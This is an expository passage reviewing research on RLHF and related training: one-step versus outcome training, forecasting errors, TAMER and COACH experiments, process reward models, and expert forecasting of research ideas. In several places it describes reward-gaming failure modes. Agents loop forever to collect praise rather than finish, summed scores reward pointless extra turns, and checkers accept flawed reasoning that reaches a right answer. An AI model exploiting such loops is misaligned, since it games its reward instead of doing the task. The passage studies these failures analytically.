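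For their k-step result, Sun and colleagues assume that a single policy can be best over the next k steps from every situation. The k-step proof in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* covers an agent that carries out all k steps of its plan before planning again.

Sun and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert policy, recorded its runs, and fitted a value estimate to the recordings. They then used that estimate to train new policies with various values of k, repeating each experiment 25 times. One-step training did well on average at Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, but much worse than longer horizons at Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upwards. On four tasks with continuous movements, it learned very little, and good results needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the task's full length. The recordings for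 those tasks may have covered only a small part of the possible positions, which would make the estimates poor wherever the expert never went. A human rater's forecasts could be better or worse than these estimates, but the experiments show that the danger described by the worst-case theorem is real.

### Why the order of actions matters more than the size of the error

In Sun and colleagues' worst-case task, the agent moves at every step to either a good position, which costs 0, or a bad one, which costs 1. The true future cost is 0 from a good position and 1 from a bad one. Suppose the estimates of future cost are 0.51 for the good position and 0.49 for the bad one. Each is off by 0.51, and that reverses their order, so the agent chooses the bad position every time. Estimates of 0.51 and 1.51 would be just as far off, but they keep the correct order, so the agent would never make a mistake.

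The restaurant booking from earlier works the same way. Asking succeeds 90% of the time and guessing 40%, a gap of 0.5. If one-step training teaches the assistant to take whichever action has the higher forecast, the result depends on the forecasts as follows:

| Forecast if it guesses | Forecast if it asks | Largest error | Trained assistant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | Asks | 90% |
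| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Asks | 90% |
| 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.24 | Asks | 90% |
| 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.26 | Guesses | 40% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Guesses | 40% |

A rater who underrates both actions by 0.40 still prefers the better one. If the rater overrates the guess and underrates the question, errors of 0.24 each are harmless. Errors of 0.26 each add up to more than the 0.5 gap between the actions, so the rater prefers the guess and the assistant loses 50 percentage points. The original raters overrated the guess by 0.3 and underrated the question by 0.4. These errors add up to 0.7, so the raters preferred the guess by 0.2.

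When raters compare actions, a rater who is too optimistic about every action by the same amount does no damage, because the formula that turns preferences into rewards in RLHF depends only on the difference between two scores.

A rater can rank future situations correctly and still prefer the wrong action. Suppose action A earns 0.3 now and leads to a situation worth 0.5, while action B earns nothing now and leads to a situation worth 0.6. A is better, by 0.8 to 0.6. A rater who values the two situations at 0.1 and 0.9 has ranked them correctly but exaggerated the difference, and so prefers B by 0.9 to 0.4. Cheng and colleagues write that only the relative ordering of situations matters, but their theorem shows only that adding the same constant to every forecast changes nothing.

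The difference in value between the best action and the next best is called the action gap, and *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) measures how hard a task is by how its gaps are distributed. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses the fact that scores off by at most Λ can change the choice only where the gap is at most 2Λ. Smaller errors therefore make wrong choices both rarer and less harmful. If small gaps are spread evenly, halving Λ halves both the number of situations in which the choice can change and the most value each wrong choice can lose, so the average loss per choice falls to about a quarter. Kolomeytsev proves a general version of this relationship and shows that its exponent can't be improved.

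Most of the damage therefore comes from gaps about the same size as the errors, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains. When a gap is much larger than the errors, the agent still picks the better action, and when it is much smaller, picking the wrong one does little harm. An exception is an error that affects a whole region of situations. If raters overrate all projects with tidy-looking code, they may prefer an action that leads to such a project even when another action is much better. Experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) support the emphasis on gaps. Changing the learning rule to widen them significantly improved agents that choose actions by approximate values.

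Step size also matters. A single token usually affects the outcome less than a whole reply does, so a rater who judges smaller steps will tend to face smaller gaps between actions and need finer judgment to order them correctly. We would need to measure how often people can do this.

### Combining foresight with the agent's own experience

Training doesn't have to rely entirely on the rater or entirely on outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mix the two using a number λ between 0 and 1. Their method changes the reward and the discount factor to

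reward = r + (1 − λ)γ × forecast for s′

discount factor = λγ

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step training on forward-looking ratings, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary outcome training. If the forecast is 0 everywhere, the result is the plain shorter horizon that Jiang and colleagues studied.

For any policy, the loss compared with the best possible policy splits exactly into two parts:

loss = regret + bias

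Regret is the part that arises because the agent hasn't fully learned the mixed objective. Bias is the part that arises because the mixed objective differs from the real one, and it is 0 if the forecasts equal V*. For one-step training, the two parts are

regret = average shortfall from the highest available rating × 1/(1 − γ)

bias = (V* at the start − highest rating at the start) + average disappointment × γ/(1 − γ)

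Disappointment here means the forecast for a situation minus the highest rating available once the agent reaches it. If γ is 0.99, an agent that falls short of the highest rating by an average of 0.01 per step has a regret of 1.

In the restaurant example, without discounting, the untrained assistant's success rate is 25 percentage points below the best possible, a loss of 0.25. Its average rating is 0.1 below the highest possible, so 0.10 of the loss is regret and the other 0.15 is bias. Training on the ratings until the assistant always guesses reduces the regret to 0 but doubles the loss to 0.50, all of it bias, because the assistant now always chooses the action with the inflated forecast.

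Cheng and colleagues give a ceiling on the bias for forecasts that are off by at most ε, after correcting for any constant offset:

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

For λ = 0, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1,000, ten times the largest possible return, so it is too loose to be useful for one-step training. A second, more informative result limits the bias by how much the forecasts underestimate situations along the best policy's route, plus how much they overestimate situations along the agent's own route. Overestimates are harder to control because the agent's route changes during training, and an agent that follows the ratings will move towards overrated situations.

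Some cautious forecasts avoid the second problem. Cheng and colleagues call a forecast improvable if every situation offers some action whose reward plus the discounted forecast for what follows is at least as high as the forecast for the situation itself. An accurate forecast of what any policy would achieve meets this condition, even if the policy is poor. When a forecast is improvable, the bias depends only on how much it undervalues the best route.

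Such forecasts can still be unhelpful. Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten positions in a row, where the best policy always moves right despite a penalty on the way, but a small reward to the left can lead a short-sighted agent the wrong way. When the forecasts were the values of a short-sighted policy and λ was 0.5, the agent failed to find the best policy. It succeeded with the values of a policy that moves at random, even though that policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting position, because those values rise and fall in the same places as V*. A rater can therefore guide the agent well while predicting its total success badly.

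In tests on simulated robots, Cheng and colleagues usually learned the forecasts from recorded runs and increased λ as the agent gained experience. This sped up learning in most tasks, though the gain was small in one and the agent may have settled on a worse solution in another. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95, and performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. Shortening the horizon helped, but a λ of 0.95 still allows an effective horizon of up to 20 steps, much longer than in one-step training.

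### Whose future does the rater predict?

An action's consequences depend on what the agent does next, so a forecast has to assume some policy. V* assumes the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards. A rater may instead predict what the current agent would do, or what a competent person would do in its place.

Suppose the present assistant always guesses the number of diners. If it did ask, it would ignore the user's reply and succeed only 30% of the time, although it could learn to use the reply and succeed 90% of the time. A rater who knows these habits and predicts them perfectly would give the following advantages:

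| | Guess | Ask | After asking, ignore the reply | After asking, use the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| **Second round** | 0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the first round, one-step training teaches the assistant to use replies but also to keep guessing instead of asking, because guessing has an advantage of 0 and asking has an advantage of −0.1. The assistant therefore still succeeds 40% of the time. If training adds up the same advantages across both steps, asking and then using the reply has a total advantage of −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5, so the assistant learns both steps at once.

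This holds in general. The expected sum of advantages over a run equals the new policy's expected return minus the assumed policy's, by the same cancellation that makes shaping safe. The assumed policy's return is fixed, so maximising the sum also maximises the true return, which Sun and colleagues note is as hard as the original problem. Choosing the highest advantage at each step is easier, but guarantees only a policy at least as good as the assumed one. Both approaches use the same information from the ratings, but only training on the sum lets a later advantage make up for an earlier sacrifice.

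One-step training can make up the difference by repeating the process. In the second round, the rater knows that the assistant now uses replies, so asking has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and the assistant learns to ask. This is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving every step against that evaluation. With exact ratings in every situation, each round extends good decisions at least one step further back from the end, so a task with fifty decisions needs at most fifty rounds. The assistant has to ask occasionally in the first round, or it can't learn how to use a reply.

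If raters continually update their ratings, each update in one-step training can be the same on average as in outcome training. In the original restaurant example, this would happen if the raters rated each action by its current advantage. The raters would then serve as a value function, but they would have to keep track of what the agent would do next as it changes. If they learn this by watching how its runs end, outcomes begin to influence the ratings again.

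A rater who assumes perfect play avoids these updates, but the assumption has to match what the agent can learn. If the assistant can never learn to use the reply, perhaps because it loses track of earlier messages, a high rating for asking lowers its success rate from 40% to 30%. A chess beginner has the same problem when copying a grandmaster's sacrifice without knowing how to follow it up.

Nor does repetition average out a rater's errors. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, discuss policy iteration in which each evaluation of the current policy is off by up to ε. The loss can remain as high as

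2γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.99, errors of 0.001 in each round's evaluations allow a loss of up to 19.8. One-step choice from an estimate of V* has the same maximum loss when the estimate is off by 0.1, a hundred times as much. In the example that reaches this maximum, the errors move to a new situation every round, always one where they can change the agent's choice. Human errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, but if they do, more rounds alone give no protection. Scherrer and Lesner reduce the maximum loss by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 here, by keeping the policies from earlier rounds and having the agent cycle through them, so that it doesn't repeat one round's mistake at every step.

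## Do people put foresight into the feedback they give?

People often put foresight into their feedback, at least in small tasks where they can see what an action leads to. They tend to reward a step for bringing the goal closer, even if its direct effect is worthless. Researchers learned this by having people train simple agents with only praise and punishment. The finding gave them a reason unrelated to safety for using short horizons, because if a rating already reflects an action's later effects, an algorithm that also adds up later ratings counts those effects twice.

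### TAMER

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent on a person's live feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes its three parts. TAMER spreads each reward over the agent's last few actions, because people need a fraction of a second to react. It fits a model that predicts the reward the person would give for any action in any situation. The agent then always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

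TAMER sets its discount factor γ to 0, so it ignores future rewards when choosing an action. It relies on the trainer to consider each action's later consequences when rewarding it, so the reward model serves as a value function. TAMER agents learned to play Tetris and to drive the underpowered car up the hill in Mountain Car.

Other researchers had also chosen short horizons for human feedback, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone found discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99 in six earlier projects, while ordinary reinforcement learning rarely uses one below 0.9. Even 0.99 gave a short horizon, because that agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

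### How praise can trap a far-sighted agent

Knox and Stone begin their explanation by noting that trainers praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the session ends when the robot arrives. (These numbers are invented.) When the robot is one step from the goal, it can finish or it can step away and back forever:

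| Discount factor γ | Value of finishing | Value of stepping away and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

The robot finishes when γ is 0 or 0.7 but never when γ is 0.9 or more, even though the trainer marked every step correctly. A large enough reward at the goal would fix this when γ is 0.99, but no finite reward is enough when γ is 1. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The shaping bonuses in the previous section avoid the problem because they cancel around every loop, but people's praise may not.

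### Knox and Stone's six experiments

Knox and Stone compared discount factors in Mountain Car and in a 30-cell grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves.

| Task | On reaching the goal | Discount factors | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Attempt ends | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Best at low values; complete failure with 18 of 19 trainers' models at 0.99 and all 19 at 1 |
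| Grid | Attempt ends | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Fell as γ rose |
| Grid | Agent goes back to the start | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Similar for all values below 1; highest at 0.99 |
| Grid, two planning methods | Either | 0.99 | Best when planning covered the whole grid |
| Mountain Car | Agent goes back to the start | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Best at 0.7; very poor above 0.9 |
| Grid with a pit, two planning methods | Either | 0.99 | Best with whole-grid planning and a return to the start |

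In the first experiment, new agents learned from reward models that Knox and Stone had fitted to 19 people's earlier feedback. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but did worse at the task. However, these people had trained a one-step agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

In the second experiment, 42 online workers therefore trained agents live, with a fixed discount factor (γ) for each agent. An agent succeeded if it reached the goal five times within 300 moves. The agents used VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's reward model with a known map of the grid. It recalculates the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so the agent nearly always does what is best for its objective, and bad planning can't explain the failures. The drop in success rate from γ = 0 to 0.7 could have been chance, but the drops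 from 0 to 0.9 and from 0 to 1 were statistically significant.

Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, a loop that would trap an agent with γ at 1. Some trainers tried to adapt. Everyone who trained an agent with γ at 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those who trained one with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer whose agent had γ at 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

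### When the task doesn't end

The results changed when reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and the rewards continued, so finishing no longer ended the praise. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a generally generous trainer does less harm. With 107 new trainers, VI-TAMER had the highest rate of full success when γ was 0.99, although its lead over the other values below 1 could have been due to chance. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human reward.

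Knox and Stone then tested what the successful agents had learned. When they started agents from each of ten cells off the best route, 18 of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten, and success was lower at shorter horizons. Agents with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, which could explain some of this gap. In a harder test, they blocked the best route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 with γ at 0.9 and one of 12 with γ at 1, but none with γ at 0 or 0.7.

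This is direct evidence that training only on immediate feedback can limit what an agent is able to do. The one-step agents had learned the trainer's route but could not find another way to the goal when that route closed. The original task did not show this weakness, because all the agents compared could complete it. A trainer could presumably have taught a one-step agent the detour, but only by rewarding the moves along it.

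VI-TAMER's advantage depended on planning over the whole grid, which is impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that simulates routes of 40 moves from the agent's current position. Agents with this planner took a median of 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Praise is again the likely cause. It made visited cells look valuable while unvisited cells kept their starting value of 0, so the agents stayed near where they had been.

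In the version with a pit, when attempts ended at the goal, the weaker planner succeeded more often than the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits. They recommended one-step learning for practical uses at the time and left longer horizons to research.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same rating throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this assumption is wrong. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating every step from −50 to +50. In the first two runs, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an acceptable dog that took a detour, and some a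 good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

People who had seen the bad dog rated the first step of that third run +9.8 on average, while those who had seen the acceptable dog rated it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog −10.8. All three groups rated the same step, but it was an improvement only for the bad dog. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour. The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. This fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, though fatigue could also explain that.

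COACH is a policy-gradient algorithm that uses a person's rating in place of the advantage, so it improves the long-run return if the ratings equal the true advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same assumption for a variant that also spreads ratings over earlier actions. Real ratings are cruder than true advantages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1, so the feedback shows whether an action was better or worse than usual but not by how much.

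The dog experiment shows that people compare a step with what the agent usually does. It is weaker evidence that they predict what the step will lead to, because a person could recognise the start of a familiar route without working out its consequences.

COACH also taught a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER managed only the three simplest. But the trainer was a co-author, and COACH's largest reward also reinforced earlier actions, so this was not one-step training. An action from a minute before still got 83% of the credit. Part of COACH's advantage therefore probably came from reinforcing actions further back in time.

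### Preferences and the value of where a clip ends

Better evidence of forecasting comes from an experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), in which people compared short clips of behaviour. The researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and usually pays a dollar or two per move. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who showed they understood the game.

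The usual method of learning from preferences assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of the rewards within it. Suppose one clip shows the van driving two cells towards its destination, another shows it driving two cells away, and each drive costs $2. The sums are equal, but the second van now has to drive back. Its regret, meaning how much more its moves cost than the best possible driving, is $4, while the first van's is $0. Regret is the negative of the sum of the moves' advantages over perfect play, so it accounts for what happens after the clip ends.

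Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward. The average prediction error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave people's actual choices a 57%, 54% and 50% chance, respectively. Neither formula predicted individual choices well. But when Knox and colleagues held the difference in summed reward constant, people still tended to prefer clips that left the van better placed, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

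Foresight was fairly easy in this game because players had practised it, knew the payoffs and could see the destination. But Knox and colleagues had designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best move was usually hard to find. People's preferences therefore reflected some foresight, even though people could not work out perfect play.

### Counting the future twice

In the restaurant example, an assistant that adds up action values gains from every pointless question it asks. Training that adds up human ratings has the same problem when each rating includes a forecast of success. One-step training on those ratings avoids it because it only compares actions available at the same moment.

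Double counting does no harm if the learned scores exactly match each action's optimal advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when preferences reflect optimal advantages but an algorithm treats the learned scores as rewards. With exact scores, the best action in every situation scores 0, as it does with a perfect forecast in reward shaping, so the best policy is the same for every discount factor.

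Preferences alone cannot guarantee that zero point. Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns a harmless loop into a source of endless reward. Subtracting 0.1 can make an agent rush to end a task it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences in small grids. Treating the scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless in these grids. In 73 of those 75 runs, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, with a reward of zero, brought the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way.

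Human feedback seems to have no stable zero point. TAMER's trainers generously praised agents that were playing badly, while the dog's trainers punished acceptable behaviour that was no better than before. The two studies used different instructions and controls, which may explain the difference. A designer who wants to add up ratings would have to find out which kind of feedback the raters are giving.

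### From grids to language models

Knox and colleagues point out that the usual practice of training assistants one reply at a time is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, because nobody has explained why later turns of the conversation should be ignored. If the scores are advantages, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. On this view, training one reply at a time works well for assistants because raters have already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

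That argument doesn't test either interpretation, and the success of these assistants can't show which one is true, because the computation is the same under both. If raters judged only the direct effect of each reply, developers would run the same code and get a more short-sighted assistant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that single-step comparisons largely remove the differences between the theories of preference that were visible in the delivery game's multi-step clips.

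The clarifying-question experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly tests this. On ambiguous requests, training on single-turn preferences raised the three models' scores by 4.1, 0.2 and 2.1 points, while training on simulated outcomes raised them by 6.6, 5.2 and 5.0. The single-turn preferences therefore contained some information about which questions would help later, but much less than the outcomes did. On unambiguous requests, training on these preferences gave one model no gain and lowered the scores of the other two. The experiment did not test human raters directly, so it remains a conjecture that people undervalue clarifying questions.

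The warning about adding up scores carries over more clearly, because it depends on arithmetic rather than on how people behave in grids. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. If a typical reply scores +2, a ten-turn conversation gets twice the total of a five-turn one that solves the same problem. With a typical score of −2, the shorter conversation gets the higher total even when the user needed more help.

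Designers may also be able to get raters to use more foresight. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to encourage people to judge by a chosen method: showing them the information the method requires, training them to use it, and changing the question they answer. Showing the information requires knowing the true rewards, which a designer wouldn't know in practice. Changing the question is much easier, but it had a significant effect only for some judging methods in some settings.

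## How accurately do people judge the long-run value of a step?

People judge a step fairly well when they can check it immediately, as they can in a mathematical solution. They do much worse when its value depends on results nobody has seen yet. In one direct test, panels of five specialists picked the better of two research ideas 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Such errors damage training more when raters share them, because adding raters cancels out only the errors they don't share.

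### Step labels in mathematics

Mathematics is a favourable case for judging steps because a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared human labels on individual steps with labels on final answers, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step was false or had to be undone to reach the right answer, so annotators had to look ahead a little as well as check whether the step was true. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found a problem ambiguous, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

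They used the labels to train a checker, a model that estimates whether the steps so far are correct. They trained another checker only on whether each solution reached the right answer. They then used each checker to help choose among 96 attempts at every test problem.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
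| Checker trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Checker trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step labels produced a slightly better checker than outcome labels did. The step checker also had a head start, because Uesato and colleagues had few human labels and so started training it from the finished outcome checker. The outcome checker had itself learned something about steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer.

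The same project included something close to one-step training. The solver wrote 96 candidates for each next step, the step checker picked one, and the solver learned to imitate the picks. Its final answers were wrong 12.9% of the time, against 12.7% for a solver that learned from whole solutions picked by the outcome checker. Judging one step at a time barely raised the error rate here, though outcomes had contributed to the step checker's judgments through its head start.

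*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. A checker trained on these labels then picked one of the model's many attempts at each problem. The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems this way. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% using a checker trained on outcomes and 61.3% picking the most common answer.

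Those two checkers had learned from different solutions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, and the ones trained with step labels did better at every amount of data. But those labels came from the large step checker, because human labels would have cost too much.

The researchers also used final answers to choose which solutions people labelled. They looked for solutions that their current checker rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the checker had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the smaller models, a similar strategy made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Choosing solutions this way requires the right answer, which developers often don't know in open-ended work.

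Reliable labels take longer to produce as the mathematics gets harder. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts checked 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Including three rounds of review, the work took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labelling 800,000 steps would take about 215,000 hours.

### Correct steps and useful steps

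A correct step may contribute nothing to a solution. Restating the question is an example, and a solver who does it ten times has made ten correct steps and no progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be

chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

This measure is the step's advantage, so a step that only restates the question scores about 0. Even a wrong step can count as progress, for example if trying it leads the solver to a better approach.

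The chance of success after a step depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and recommend using a different model from the one in training. If a model acts as its own prover, the step rewards lead to the same updates as ordinary outcome training. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step. Suppose the model in training succeeds 10% of the time after step A and 2% of the time after step B. A stronger prover could make K attempts with that model and count a success if any of them worked. Its chance of success would be 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is 0.10 after step A and 0.02 after step B.

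| Attempts (K) | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

Human experts could go wrong in the same way as the 500-attempt prover. An engineer who could rescue a project after either of two design decisions may see little difference between them, even if the agent could complete the project after only one of them.

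Setlur and colleagues added progress rewards to the outcome reward, which made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using an outcome checker alone and raised accuracy by more than 6%. The progress estimates came from simulated completions, so the results support asking about progress but don't show that people can judge it.

Developers often use simulated completions to avoid paying for human labels. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often these completions reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared a checker trained on about 264,000 samples with human labels with one trained on 860,000 samples with simulated labels. The human-label checker scored 56.5 out of 100 at locating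 the first error in a solution, while the simulation-label checker scored 40.1. But the human-label checker did slightly worse at choosing among eight solutions, with 64.9% correct against 65.9%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that human labels record whether a step is correct, while simulated completions estimate whether the solution will eventually succeed. They also found that testing checkers by having them choose among finished solutions favors those that accept flawed reasoning when it happens to reach the right answer. So designers who want ratings of long-run value can't assume that people who are good at finding mistakes will also be good at predicting success.

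*SCAN* (2025) points out that simulated completions measure the prospects of whichever model does the completing. A correct step looks wrong if that model can't finish the problem, and a wrong step looks right if the model later corrects it (*Beyond the First Error*, 2025). Labelling close to a million steps this way also required about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

Raters can directly judge whether a step by a tool-using agent makes progress. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives a step +1 if it clearly advances the task (which includes reducing uncertainty or correcting an earlier error), 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it does harm. Under these instructions, the assistant in the restaurant example would probably get credit for asking how many people were coming. But such judgments seem less consistent than judgments of results. *The Art of Building Verifiers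 for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automated checkers agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome in all three settings, and attributes this to judgments of process being more subjective.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Choosing a research idea is a harder test of foresight, because a sound idea can still fail. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas and their measured results from published papers. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. They then asked 25 natural language processing researchers to predict the winners of 45 pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

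The majority vote of the five specialists was right on 48.9% of the pairs. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raised this to 60.0%. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool for older papers. It was right on 64.4%. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs it reached 77%, while untrained models did no better than chance.

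The specialists judged only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35% and 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset, and the trained model did worse on them than on the full set. The result is still poor, given that the specialists were judging ideas in their own field and most had published on the topic.

The trained model's score shows that the written descriptions contained useful clues about the results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found the same with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small, 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% after training on results, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. Some of the results that specialists misjudged were therefore predictable, and training on past outcomes was enough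 for a model to learn to predict them.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas before the projects began, and a new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

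| Average score (1–10) | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| **Effectiveness, human ideas** | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| **Effectiveness, AI ideas** | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall, human ideas** | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| **Overall, AI ideas** | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas. After execution, they scored lower on every measure, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Across individual ideas, the scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated.

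Ordinary disagreement between reviewers would weaken the correlation, but it wouldn't explain why the average effectiveness score fell by 1.9 points for AI ideas and only 0.05 for human ideas. The reviewers seem to have shared a preference for something in the AI ideas that didn't predict results. One-step training on the earlier scores would have taught a model to produce more of what they liked.

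### Agreement is not accuracy

Most fields have no record of which ideas would have worked, so developers often measure the quality of ratings by how well raters agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic project, asked 10 AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

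Before discussion, another researcher agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after. Researchers had strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion, so a developer who trained only on confident judgments would have no feedback on most decisions.

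For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the chosen label on 77% of them. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% is sometimes called the accuracy of human experts, but nobody carried out the proposals, so it measures only agreement with other researchers. The difference can be large. If two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability

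a² + (1 − a)²

Two raters agree on about 77% of pairs whether each is right 87% of the time or wrong 87% of the time.

Individual predictions by Wen and colleagues' specialists matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right less than half the time. Because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time, only about six percentage points less than the specialists did.

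A better test of research judgment is whether a person's choices lead to good results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts and a set of AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks, with at least two experts for each task. The experts and models decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

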